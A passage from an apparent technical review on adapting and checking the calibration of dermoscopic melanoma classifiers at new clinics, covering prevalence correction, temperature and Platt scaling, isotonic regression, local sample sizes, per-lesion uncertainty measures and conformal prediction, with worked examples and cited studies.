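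The hospital needs only the two prevalences. The old one is the share of melanomas among the images as sampled for training, which may differ from their share in the image collection. With the balanced sampling that Hernández-Pérez and colleagues used, for example, the old prevalence is one in eight. The new prevalence has to be accurate too. If a clinic enters 4% when the true prevalence is 2%, a lesion with a real risk of 3% gets a probability of 5.9% and crosses a 5% biopsy threshold.

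A clinic that doesn't know its prevalence can estimate it from undiagnosed images with a method called expectation maximisation. The method starts from the old prevalence, corrects every score, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats. At the invented clinic with 1,000 lesions and 20 melanomas, the balanced classifier's estimate starts at 50%, falls to 16.7%, 7.9% and 5.0%, and settles at the correct 2%.

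Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this procedure reaches the best-fitting prevalence. In their tests on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and retinal images, it beat two newer methods, provided they first calibrated the classifier well on data from the old site. They also recommend using the average calibrated score at the old site as the old prevalence. Otherwise, the procedure can estimate a change in prevalence when none has occurred.

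One of the newer methods estimates prevalence from the share of images the classifier assigns to each category and its known error rates. In the invented clinic, the classifier flags 10% of lesions, which implies a prevalence of 2% if sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 91.6%. But if specificity had slipped to 90% at the new site, the classifier would flag 11.6% of lesions, and a calculation using the old specificity would put prevalence at 4%. Expectation maximisation has the same weakness, so both methods will overestimate prevalence if a new camera raises the scores of harmless moles.

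### Intercept adjustment

With some diagnosed local lesions, the hospital can estimate the shift directly:

z_new = z + a

Here a is the calibration intercept from the section on measuring probabilities, fitted to the local diagnoses. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, describes the same adjustment. After the adjustment, the scores of the lesions used for the fit add up to the number of melanomas among them.

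Adjusting the intercept corrects the shift whatever its cause. If a camera raises every lesion's log-odds by 0.5, the adjustment removes that increase along with the effect of any difference in prevalence. But it assumes that every lesion needs the same shift. If the scores are too extreme, a single shift can correct their average but leaves the highest scores too high and the lowest too low. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* warns that adjusting the intercept is typically not enough for a model developed on a small sample, because such a model has probably overfitted.

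### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the network's output numbers by a constant T before the softmax. With two categories, this amounts to

z_new = z / T

A computer chooses the temperature, T, that minimises the cross-entropy on a set of diagnosed images. A temperature of 2 halves every raw score, so a score of 2 becomes 1 and the probability falls from 88% to 73%. A score of −2 becomes −1, and the probability rises from 12% to 27%. Temperatures above 1 move probabilities towards 50%, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it.

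The method assumes that the scores are too extreme, or too cautious, by the same factor on both sides of 50%. It can't repair a wrong prevalence, because dividing by a positive number never changes a score's sign. A lesion scored above 50% stays above 50% at any temperature. The classifier with balanced training shows the consequence. For its scores at the invented clinic, the best temperature is 0.97, which hardly changes them:

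| Lesions | Real risk | Score after balanced training | With the best temperature | With an intercept of −3.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 80 | 10% | 84% | 85% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 33% | 1% |
| 800 | 0.125% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 0.125% |

With the best temperature, all 1,000 lesions still score above 5%, so the clinic would biopsy every one. The intercept shift restores the correct probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in everyday photographs. Even without a shift between sites, the average predicted probability for each category after temperature scaling still differed from how often that category occurred.

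Developers like temperature scaling because it fits only one number and often reduces ECE greatly. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of cervical cell images, temperature scaling cut the ECE of three networks by 85% to 95%. The fitted temperatures were well below 1, so the networks' original probabilities had been underconfident. Two of the temperatures stopped at about 0.25, the lowest value the search allowed, so an even lower temperature might have fitted better. For skin lesions, *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.91% after temperature scaling. A new hospital can learn little from such a figure unless the test images come from a site that supplied neither the training images nor the images used to fit the temperature.

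### Intercept and slope together

Platt scaling estimates a shift and a slope at the same time:

z_new = c + b × z

This regression also defines the calibration slope, but here it is used to change the scores. Setting b to 1 gives the intercept adjustment, and setting c to 0 gives temperature scaling with T = 1/b. Suppose the balanced classifier's log-odds were also twice as large as they should be. The right formula is then −3.89 + 0.5 × z, and a raw score of 2 becomes −2.89, or 5.3%. Prevalence correction alone would have given 13%. Shifting the score by −3.89 first and then dividing by 2 would have given 28%, so temperature scaling has to come before prevalence correction.

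Classifiers with several diagnoses can use a separate shift for each one. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image tasks but none in dermoscopy, recommends using these shifts together with a temperature and weighting the images by local prevalence. For a classifier with eight diagnoses, the hospital must then estimate eight shifts and one temperature, and it may have only a few local cases of the rarest diagnoses. For biopsy decisions, it can avoid estimating all nine numbers by recalibrating only the melanoma score.

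Platt scaling assumes the calibration plot is a straight line on the log-odds scale. It will leave errors if the classifier is right for low and high scores but wrong in between. It also applies one line to all patients, so it can't correct a classifier that overstates the risk for young patients and understates it for old ones. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that simple updates work poorly when the features that predict disease have different effects at the new site. The hospital might then need to retrain part of the network, which takes much more data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting a model never beat simple recalibration and often needed substantially more data to do as well. But that comparison was of clinical prediction models, and retraining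 an image network can also teach it new visual features.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the straight line and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It chooses the function f that minimises

Σ (y_i − f(p_i))²

on the condition that f never decreases as the score rises. As before, y_i is 1 for melanoma and 0 for anything else.

To find f, a computer sorts the lesions by score and merges neighbours whenever the observed risk would otherwise fall as the score rises. Suppose six lesions score 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 20% and 40%, and those at 4%, 20% and 40% are melanomas. The method merges the lesions at 4%, 6% and 8% and gives each a probability of 33%, because one of the three is a melanoma. The lesion at 2% gets 0%, and the top two get 100%.

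Those extremes show how the method fails in small samples. Every lesion that scores below the lowest-scoring melanoma gets a probability of exactly 0%, however few melanomas the sample contains. At a clinic with 20 melanomas, that lowest score depends on a single patient, and the next patient to score slightly lower would be given a risk of 0%.

### Melanomas ranked below moles

Any strictly increasing adjustment of a two-class score keeps every pair of lesions in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. The prevalence correction, the intercept adjustment, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are all adjustments of this kind. Isotonic regression can create ties, which can change the AUROC. In the example with six lesions, it raises the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89, but only because it uses the diagnoses of those same lesions to give tied scores to the ones in the wrong order.

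Temperature scaling can slightly change the order of lesions by melanoma score when a classifier has more than two diagnoses. Suppose one lesion has raw outputs of 0 for melanoma, 1 for nevus and −10 for keratosis, and another has 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Their melanoma scores are 27% and 29%. At a temperature of 2, the scores become 38% and 31%, so the order reverses. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that calibrating each network in an ensemble separately before averaging may also alter the combined result. A hospital that calibrates an ensemble such as ADAE this way should measure the AUROC again.

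Recalibration that keeps lesions in the same order has the same effect on biopsy decisions as choosing a better threshold. After the intercept shift, biopsying lesions with a probability above 5% selects the same lesions as a threshold of 72% on the balanced classifier's raw scores. One of the invented clinic's melanomas is among the 800 lowest-scoring lesions, and this kind of recalibration cannot flag it without also flagging the other 799.

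The Australian test of Moleanalyzer-Pro shows this limit. Melanomas were common even among the lesions the system cleared. Recalibration could have made the scores match the real risks, but the average risk in both the flagged and the cleared groups would still have been far above any sensible biopsy threshold.

### The 2025 comparison under distribution shift

Many hospitals will receive a classifier that the developer has already recalibrated on data from the original site. Roschewitz and colleagues tested how well such corrections work at a new site. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, four of them medical: classifying breast density on mammograms from different scanners, disease on chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, and tissue on slides with different staining. None used dermoscopic images. They fitted every correction without diagnosed images from the new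 sources, so the study can't show how much local diagnoses would have helped.

For single networks, the most effective step was adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used to fit the correction. Roschewitz and colleagues labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every category, and used about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration on the new sources in all eight tasks, including the four medical ones. Once they accounted for the textures, they found no significant difference between temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a newer method designed for distribution shift. Better calibration on new sources often came with worse calibration at the original one for the chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and in two of the non-medical tasks.

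Averaging three networks also improved calibration, though adding the textures to averaged networks often worsened it on the mammograms, retinal photographs and tissue slides. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging calibrated better on new sources, while fitting one after averaging tended to calibrate better at the original source. Networks built on foundation models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, in both medical and non-medical tasks.

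These results are less useful for biopsy decisions than they appear. The ECE in the comparison measures confidence in the top diagnosis, and only the chest X-ray and retinal tasks combined a medical shift with a change in prevalence. The textures presumably help by making networks less confident on unfamiliar images, which in a two-class melanoma classifier means scores closer to 50%. A temperature of 2 turns a melanoma score of 1% into 9%, so a 5% threshold would send many ordinary moles for biopsy.

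A correction fitted at the source can also help without being sufficient. On one set of smartphone images, ECE fell from 21.1% to 11.6%. The section on referral covers this case.

### Changing the training data

Developers can also try to improve calibration before the classifier reaches any hospital. May, Caton and Dondio (2026), in *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, trained two networks on the SIIM-ISIC 2020 images and altered a random part of the training images. Two of their four methods blend or splice pairs of images, and the other two apply randomly chosen changes. One of the latter, TrivialAugment, gave the lowest ECE for both networks:

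| Network | ECE without alterations | ECE with TrivialAugment | AUROC without alterations | AUROC with TrivialAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0500 | 0.0179 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.0207 | 0.0168 | 0.884 | 0.884 |

The study did not test an unseen site. May and colleagues split one collection into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets, and don't mention keeping each patient's images in the same set. The test set would contain only about 58 melanomas. Since melanomas make up 1.8% of the collection, a classifier that gave every lesion a 0% probability of melanoma would have an ECE of about 0.018, roughly the same as the best results in the table. The larger improvement, for EfficientNet-B0, probably reflects a real change in its scores, but the study doesn't show that the probabilities became useful for finding melanomas.

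To study the effect of combining image collections, Kim, Gaibor and colleagues (2024), in *Melanoma Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained 24 kinds of network on 54 combinations of up to ten public collections. They concluded that networks trained on three or more collections were better calibrated, but their published figures do not always fit this conclusion. A network trained on eight collections had an ECE of 0.046, while a different network trained only on the 2019 challenge images had an ECE of 0.040. Comparisons like this also mix the effect of the data with that of the network design.

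Some of Kim and colleagues' results come close to a test on unseen sites, though that wasn't their aim either. Their three best networks for the Derm7pt images, none of which had trained on that collection, detected 64% to 67% of its melanomas, with AUROCs of about 0.85. On a Kaggle collection that had supplied training images, the best networks detected 97% to 99%. Unfamiliar images can't explain the whole gap, because sensitivity was only 61% to 66% on the 2018 challenge images, even though two of the three networks had trained on images from that challenge.

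### How many local melanomas

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend testing a model at a new site on at least 100 patients with the disease, and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such numbers as a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. They simulated 100 studies of a covid-19 model whose predictions were correct by design, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the calibration curves showed observed risks from 0% to about 30%. A hospital that corrected its scores to match one of those curves could easily make them worse.

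The invented clinic gives a sense of scale. The table assumes that its classifier is already well calibrated and shows how far chance alone could move a fitted correction, using standard large-sample formulas:

| Melanomas | Lesions | A real risk of 5% could become (intercept adjustment) | 95% margin for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.0% to 8.1% | ±0.28 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4.0% to 6.2% | ±0.13 |
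| 200 | 10,000 | 4.3% to 5.8% | ±0.09 |

Twenty melanomas are enough for an intercept adjustment if the error is as large as the one from balanced training, but too few for fine corrections near the threshold. With about 100, Platt scaling becomes reasonable. Isotonic regression should be used only with at least 200 melanomas and a clearly curved calibration plot.

A classifier that separates lesions less well needs more melanomas to estimate its calibration slope with the same precision. For the covid-19 model, which had an AUROC of 0.77, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* reports that estimating the slope to within ±0.15 would take 408 patients who deteriorated. The invented clinic, whose classifier has an AUROC of 0.94, would need about 70 melanomas for the same margin. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a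 predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests first choosing a target, such as a 90% chance that the updated model's slope lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and then simulating how much data would achieve it.

### Why biopsied lesions are not enough

Lesions with a pathology report are the easiest to collect, but melanoma is more common among them than among all the lesions seen at a clinic that screens ordinary moles. Suppose the invented clinic's doctors biopsy 100 of the 1,000 lesions and find 18 melanomas. If the clinic uses 18% as its prevalence instead of 2%, every lesion's odds of melanoma will be almost 11 times too high. A mole with a real risk of 1% will get a probability of 9.8%.

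Fitting an intercept to the biopsied lesions is unsafe because doctors don't choose them by the classifier's score alone. They also consider whether a mole has grown, bled or worried the patient, so among lesions with the same score, those they biopsy are more likely to be melanomas than those they leave. In PROVE-AI, selection mattered even among biopsied lesions, because melanoma was much more common in those enrolled than in those not enrolled.

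If the clinic can't follow up every lesion it leaves in place, it can follow a random sample and weight the results. For example, if it follows one in nine, each followed lesion counts nine times. To estimate the slope, it can combine all its melanomas with a random sample of the other lesions, because this selection changes only the intercept. It must then correct the intercept using the true prevalence. Benign lesions that doctors chose to biopsy can't replace the random sample, because they weren't selected at random.

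### Confirming the correction

A fitted correction always looks well calibrated on the lesions used to fit it. After Platt scaling, the calibration intercept on those lesions is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, even if the sample was tiny and the correction will fail on the next patients. Isotonic regression gives an ECE of 0 on the same lesions when they are grouped by their new scores. The hospital therefore needs to test the correction on a second sample of different patients, preferably collected later.

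*CalibCause* (2026), a study of diabetic eye disease, adapted the boundaries between disease grades to a new site using 200 diagnosed images from that site, which it kept separate from the test images. It repeated the procedure with 30 random draws, which shows how much the correction depends on which patients are in the sample. A hospital with few melanomas can do something similar by dividing its patients into ten groups, fitting the correction on nine and testing it on the tenth, and repeating this until each group has been the test group once.

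The hospital should use the second sample to compare the original and corrected scores by calibration plot, Brier score, and the numbers of missed melanomas and needless biopsies at its threshold. If that sample contains only 20 melanomas, the hospital can confirm that the correction fixed a large error, such as the one from balanced training, but not that it fixed a small one.

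## Estimating the uncertainty of a single diagnosis

Calibration is measured over groups of lesions, so a doctor can't tell from even a well-calibrated score whether the network was trained on images of anything like the lesion on the screen. Several methods estimate the uncertainty of each diagnosis. A clinic can use these estimates to decide which diagnoses to withhold, if wrong diagnoses tend to have high uncertainty.

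### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image, which may be blurred or show an early melanoma that looks exactly like a nevus. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, usually because it was trained on too few similar images. As Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente explain in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), more training data or a larger network can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

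A melanoma score of 50% could reflect either kind. To separate them, developers obtain several predictions for the same image, from several networks or from several runs of one network, and compare them. The predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty of the average prediction:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄_k × log(p̄_k)

Here p̄_k is the average score for diagnosis k, the sum runs over all diagnoses, and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis has a score of 100%. It is highest when all diagnoses have equal scores, and this maximum is 0.69 when there are two diagnoses.

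Mutual information is the part of this entropy that comes from differences between the M predictions:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) × Σ H(p_m)

The second term is the average entropy of the individual predictions and serves as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information itself estimates epistemic uncertainty. In this example, four networks score three lesions for melanoma:

| Lesion | The four scores | Average score | Entropy | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
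|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| C | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Lesions A and B have the same average score and the same entropy. All four networks give an uncertain answer for lesion A, while for lesion B each network gives a confident answer that depends on which network the clinic uses. If lesion C is a melanoma, all four networks are wrong and neither measure signals the error.

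Entropy is also a poor guide to close biopsy decisions. With two diagnoses, it depends only on the average score and peaks at 50%. At a clinic with a 5% biopsy threshold, a lesion scored 5% is the borderline case, and one scored 30% clearly needs a biopsy. But their entropies are 0.20 and 0.61, so sorting by entropy ranks the second lesion as more uncertain. *MelanomaNet* (2025), which describes a classifier for the 2019 challenge images, flags a prediction as unreliable when its entropy exceeds 0.5. With natural logarithms, an 80% to 20% split between two diagnoses just reaches that level. A lesion scored 90% nevus and 10% melanoma has an entropy of 0.33 and is not flagged, although its melanoma risk is twice the clinic's biopsy threshold.

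The spread of the individual scores is more informative near the threshold. An average of 5% is fairly stable if all four networks give 5%, but not if three give 1% and the fourth gives 17%.

### Ensembles, dropout and distances

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained independently from different random weights, so the copies learn somewhat different features. They tend to give similar scores for images like those in the training data, because they were all trained to classify those correctly, but their scores can differ more on other images. The software averages the copies' scores for a photograph and measures their spread. Five copies need five times as much computation and storage as one. ADAE already runs 90 networks on each photograph, so a hospital using its open-source code could calculate the mutual information with almost no extra computation.

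Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units for each image, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The software normally stops doing this after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout it continues, so each run on the same photograph uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different score. The software then treats these runs like the members of an ensemble.

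Training takes no more computation than usual, but every diagnosis takes several runs. *MelanomaNet* uses ten. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) combines dropout with an ensemble of three networks and runs each network 20 times, for a total of 60 runs per photograph. Xu and colleagues use 80 runs for a related method and mention an earlier method that used 128.

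The spread between dropout runs is a questionable measure of what the network has learned, because it depends partly on how many units the developer chose to switch off, and in which layers. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which dropout gave much the same uncertainty everywhere, including for inputs far from the training data. A more flexible approach, variational inference, learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight and draws new weights for each run. However, networks trained this way are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

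Xu and colleagues tried to improve variational inference by penalising confident errors and uncertain correct predictions during training. On HAM10000, the share of predictions that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 79% to 84%. But accuracy also rose, from 81% to 85%, which could account for most of the gain. The test images came from the same collection as the training images and included only 62 melanomas.

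Distance-based methods need one network and one run. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, its features, which can be treated as a point in space. For every diagnosis, the method stores a central point, or centroid, of the training images. In DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, the score for a diagnosis falls with the distance d between the new image and that centroid:

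score = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With σ = 1, a mole at a distance of 0.5 from the nevus centroid and 2 from the melanoma centroid scores 0.88 for nevus and 0.14 for melanoma. A patch of eczema at distances of 4 and 4.5 scores 0.0003 and 0.00004. Unlike softmax scores, these don't have to add up to 1, so both can be low. This suggests that the image resembles neither diagnosis. If the software rescales the scores to add up to 1, that information is lost, because the mole then scores 87% for nevus and the eczema 89%.

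Distances only help if the network places unfamiliar diseases far from familiar ones, and often it doesn't. Xu and colleagues trained a network to sort chest X-rays into pneumonia, COVID-19 and no findings, then gave it 8,500 X-rays of other lung conditions. The Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely the training images of each class are spread, separated the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.61. The network's ordinary confidence reached 0.71, and the best version of their own method reached 0.75. An AUROC of 0.75 means that if one unfamiliar and one familiar image were picked at random, the method would rate the unfamiliar one as more familiar about a quarter of the time.

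Hospitals can't add most of these methods to a finished product. An ensemble requires the training data, and dropout and distances require access to the network's internals. A hospital whose commercial classifier provides only scores can still average the scores from several photographs and use conformal prediction, both described below.

### Five methods on 92,092 images

In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) compared five methods on the same task. They collected 92,092 images from 18 sources in the ISIC archive. About 90% were dermoscopic, and about 30% showed malignant lesions. They set aside 3,289 images with an indeterminate diagnosis and used 5,920 of the others as a test set. All methods used the same type of network, with one output for malignant or not malignant and another for five diagnostic groups.

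Besides an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and DUQ, the comparison included DropConnect, which switches off individual connections instead of whole units, and Flipout, a form of variational inference. The baseline was an ordinary network with softmax scores. These are the results for malignant against not malignant:

| Method | Runs per image | Accuracy | ECE | Share of entropy from differences between runs | AUROC for telling right from wrong |
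|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 91.1% | 0.035 | – | 0.881 |
| Ensemble | 5 | 92.6% | 0.013 | 16.1% | 0.889 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5 | 92.7% | 0.043 | 38.7% | 0.877 |
| DropConnect | 5 | 92.7% | 0.057 | 2.6% | 0.885 |
| Flipout | 5 | 86.8% | 0.020 | 0.0% | 0.842 |
| DUQ | 1 | 90.9% | 0.033 | – | 0.879 |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Apart from Flipout, whose training was unstable, all the methods are within 0.012 of each other. The ensemble's advantage is in calibration. Its ECE was also the lowest for the five diagnostic groups, at 0.019 against 0.059 for the baseline. This ECE only measures confidence in the top diagnosis, not whether lesions given a 5% risk of malignancy are malignant 5% of the time. Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, might also have closed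 part of the gap between the baseline and the ensemble.

Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect had worse ECEs than the baseline, so running a model several times doesn't guarantee better probabilities. The methods also split entropy very differently on the same images. Differences between runs, which mutual information measures, accounted for 39% of the entropy with dropout, 16% with the ensemble and practically none with Flipout. These figures should be closer if mutual information cleanly measured missing knowledge. A clinic therefore can't use a mutual information threshold from one method with another, and should be cautious about telling a doctor that a particular lesion is "unfamiliar" because of its mutual information.

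The methods agreed much more on which lesions were hard to classify. Koole and colleagues ranked the test images by each method's entropy and compared the rankings. The rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) ranged from 0.54 between DropConnect and Flipout to 0.91 between DUQ and the ensemble. DUQ reproduced most of the ensemble's ranking with one run instead of five. All the networks had the same design and training images, so they probably agreed more than unrelated classifiers would. For the same reason, a second method is not an independent check on the first.

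High entropy did pick out ambiguous lesions, as every method gave higher average entropy to the 3,289 indeterminate images than to the test set. The ensemble's average was 0.16 on the test set and 0.39 on the indeterminate images. Withholding the most uncertain fifth of the ensemble's test diagnoses lowered the error rate among the rest from 7.4% to 2.5%, so the withheld fifth contained nearly three-quarters of all the errors. The figures don't show how many of the remaining errors were missed cancers.

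Entropy did not reliably flag images that nearly every network misclassified. For each method, Koole and colleagues grouped the test images by how many of the other four methods misclassified them. Average entropy rose with that number at first but fell for images that all four misclassified, where overconfidence was highest. Some of these images may be mislabeled in the archive. The others presumably show malignant lesions that look benign, or the reverse, like lesion C in the example above. A clinic that refers only lesions with high entropy will accept the classifier's answer for many of the lesions that every network is most likely to misclassify.

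Every method had its lowest accuracy and highest average entropy on images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital, which have a white background, while images from the other sources have a black one. The ensemble classified 72% of the hospital's images correctly, compared with 63% for the next best method. High entropy was a useful warning here because the classifier was less accurate on these images.

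To test whether the background was the cause, Koole and colleagues changed it to black in 16 of these images. Entropy for malignant versus not malignant fell with all five methods. For the ensemble, it fell from 0.50 to 0.43, still far above the average of 0.16 for the whole test set. The background therefore seems to explain only part of the problem. The edit also changed the contrast around each lesion. Koole and colleagues did not report accuracy on the edited images because one changed diagnosis would have shifted it by six percentage points.

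Shortcuts can also lower entropy. Almost all the benign lesions with very low entropy were photographed with a measurement marker, which the networks had apparently learned to associate with harmless lesions. Koole and colleagues noticed this by eye and did not count the cases. The networks could confidently diagnose a melanoma as benign if it was photographed beside such a marker.

The study has no external test. Its images come from varied sources, but the training and test images come from the same pool, so it can't show whether entropy would still rank errors well at a hospital that supplied no images. No dermatologist examined the high-entropy lesions to see whether doctors also found them hard. There is almost no evidence for darker skin, because the test set had practically no malignant lesions on skin type VI and between three and six on types IV and V. Entropy was lower on darker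 skin, but Koole and colleagues attribute this to the lack of malignant cases, not to better performance.

### Confidence at hospitals left out of training

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested a change of hospital. They pooled four dermoscopic collections, including HAM10000 and the 2020 ISIC images, and trained networks to separate benign from malignant lesions. In two experiments, they left all images from one hospital out of training, either Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York or the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, and tested the network on those images. In a third, they left out both harmless and actinic keratoses, counting the actinic ones as malignant.

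They compared nine ways of scoring confidence by withholding the least confident diagnoses one at a time, recording the error rate among the rest after each step, and averaging these rates. With ordinary softmax confidence, the average was 0.54% on images from familiar sources and 0.80% on images from the two left-out hospitals. On the left-out keratoses it was 49%, about the same as random guessing, and even the most confident diagnoses were often wrong. The best method for keratoses lowered the average only to 45.5%. The low rates in the other tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the pooled images show benign lesions and a network can reach a low error rate while missing many cancers.

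No method reliably beat softmax confidence across the study's four types of medical image. One method did best on the New York images but poorly on the Barcelona ones, so a hospital can't choose a method based on another hospital's results. In dermoscopy, the results with Monte Carlo dropout matched those of the ordinary network to three digits in all four kinds of test, which suggests that the repeated runs gave nearly identical scores or that dropout was not active. On chest X-rays, it brought a small improvement.

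Two earlier comparisons came to similar conclusions. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that softmax confidence was the best method overall for general image classification. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that no advanced method consistently outperformed it on medical images. A developer promoting a more elaborate measure should therefore show that it beats softmax confidence on images from a new hospital.

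### Several photographs of one lesion

A clinic can also obtain several scores by taking several photographs. When Hekler and colleagues averaged the scores of six photographs per lesion at German hospitals that had supplied no training images, the ECE fell from 0.131 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.159) to 0.072 (0.052 to 0.093). Averaging over one photograph and five digitally altered copies of it gave 0.086, about three-quarters of the improvement, with no extra work for the doctor. When they repeated the analysis five times with a different starting photograph, the ECE for single photographs stayed between 0.127 and 0.137, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of photograph.

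Averaging probably helps because an overconfident score for one photograph is often combined with a more moderate score for another, which pulls the average towards the middle. It can't correct errors that all six photographs share. For instance, melanomas made up 26% of the training images but 45% of the German lesions, and taking more photographs of each lesion doesn't correct for that difference in prevalence. The network also only had to distinguish melanomas from nevi, in lesions that doctors already found suspicious.

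A busy clinic may not have time to take six photographs of each lesion, but Hekler and colleagues found that even one additional photograph improved both accuracy and calibration. A clinic could also take a few photographs and use only the one with the most confident score. Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues tested this approach in *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026), using nine pretrained networks and six collections with several images per case. On average, the networks gave two images of the same case different diagnoses half the time.

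One of the collections was a part of HAM10000, with 1,956 lesions that doctors had photographed two to six times through a dermatoscope. Picking a correctly classified photograph whenever there was one, which requires already knowing the diagnosis, would have raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that also counts false alarms, by 14.5 points over a random choice. Picking the photograph classified with the most confidence raised it by 3.3 points, and averaging the scores raised it by 3.6. When only some photographs of a case led to the right diagnosis, confidence was a weak guide to which ones did, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.70 across the collections. A clinic that has several photographs of a lesion should therefore average their scores and look more closely when the scores differ widely.

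### Conformal prediction

The methods so far produce a number that may or may not relate to the chance of an error. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses instead, such as "melanoma or nevus", with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. This share is the conformal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

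1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.2 for a coverage of 80%.
2. Collect n lesions with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
3. For each of them, calculate s = 1 − (the classifier's score for the correct diagnosis). A high s means the classifier was badly wrong.
4. Sort the n values of s from low to high, and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
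5. For a new lesion, include every diagnosis whose score is at least 1 − q.

Suppose a clinic has nine such lesions, and the classifier gave their correct diagnoses scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. The values of s, which are one minus each score, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90. For a coverage of 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest value of s, 0.65, and a diagnosis needs a score of at least 0.35 to enter the set.

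| New lesion | Melanoma | Nevus | Keratosis | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 | nevus |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | melanoma, nevus |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | empty |

The third set is empty because no score reaches 0.35. Some versions of the method always include at least the highest-scoring diagnosis. For a coverage of 90%, the position is 9, q is 0.90, and any diagnosis with a score of 0.10 or more enters the set, so the set for lesion 2 contains all three diagnoses. For 95%, the position would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the clinic would have to include every diagnosis for every lesion until it has collected at least 19 lesions.

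The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct diagnosis) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)

and the reasoning behind it is short. If the new lesion comes from the same source as the other nine, its own s is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten values are sorted. It lands in one of the lowest eight places with a probability of 8 in 10, and in exactly those cases the set contains the correct diagnosis. (The upper limit also assumes that no two values are tied.) Nothing in this argument requires a good classifier. With a poor one the guarantee still holds, but the sets become large or arbitrary.

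The 80% probability accounts for chance in the choice of both the nine lesions and the new one. Once the clinic has its nine, the coverage for future patients is fixed and could be well above or below 80%. A formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives a 95% probability that it lies between 52% and 97%. They recommend using about 1,000 lesions, which for a 90% target keeps the coverage between roughly 88% and 92%.

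### Coverage for melanoma

The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of lesions, so it doesn't ensure 90% coverage for melanomas, for patients with dark skin or for the particular lesion being diagnosed. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that meets a 90% target by always covering the correct answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. They add that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible image without further assumptions.

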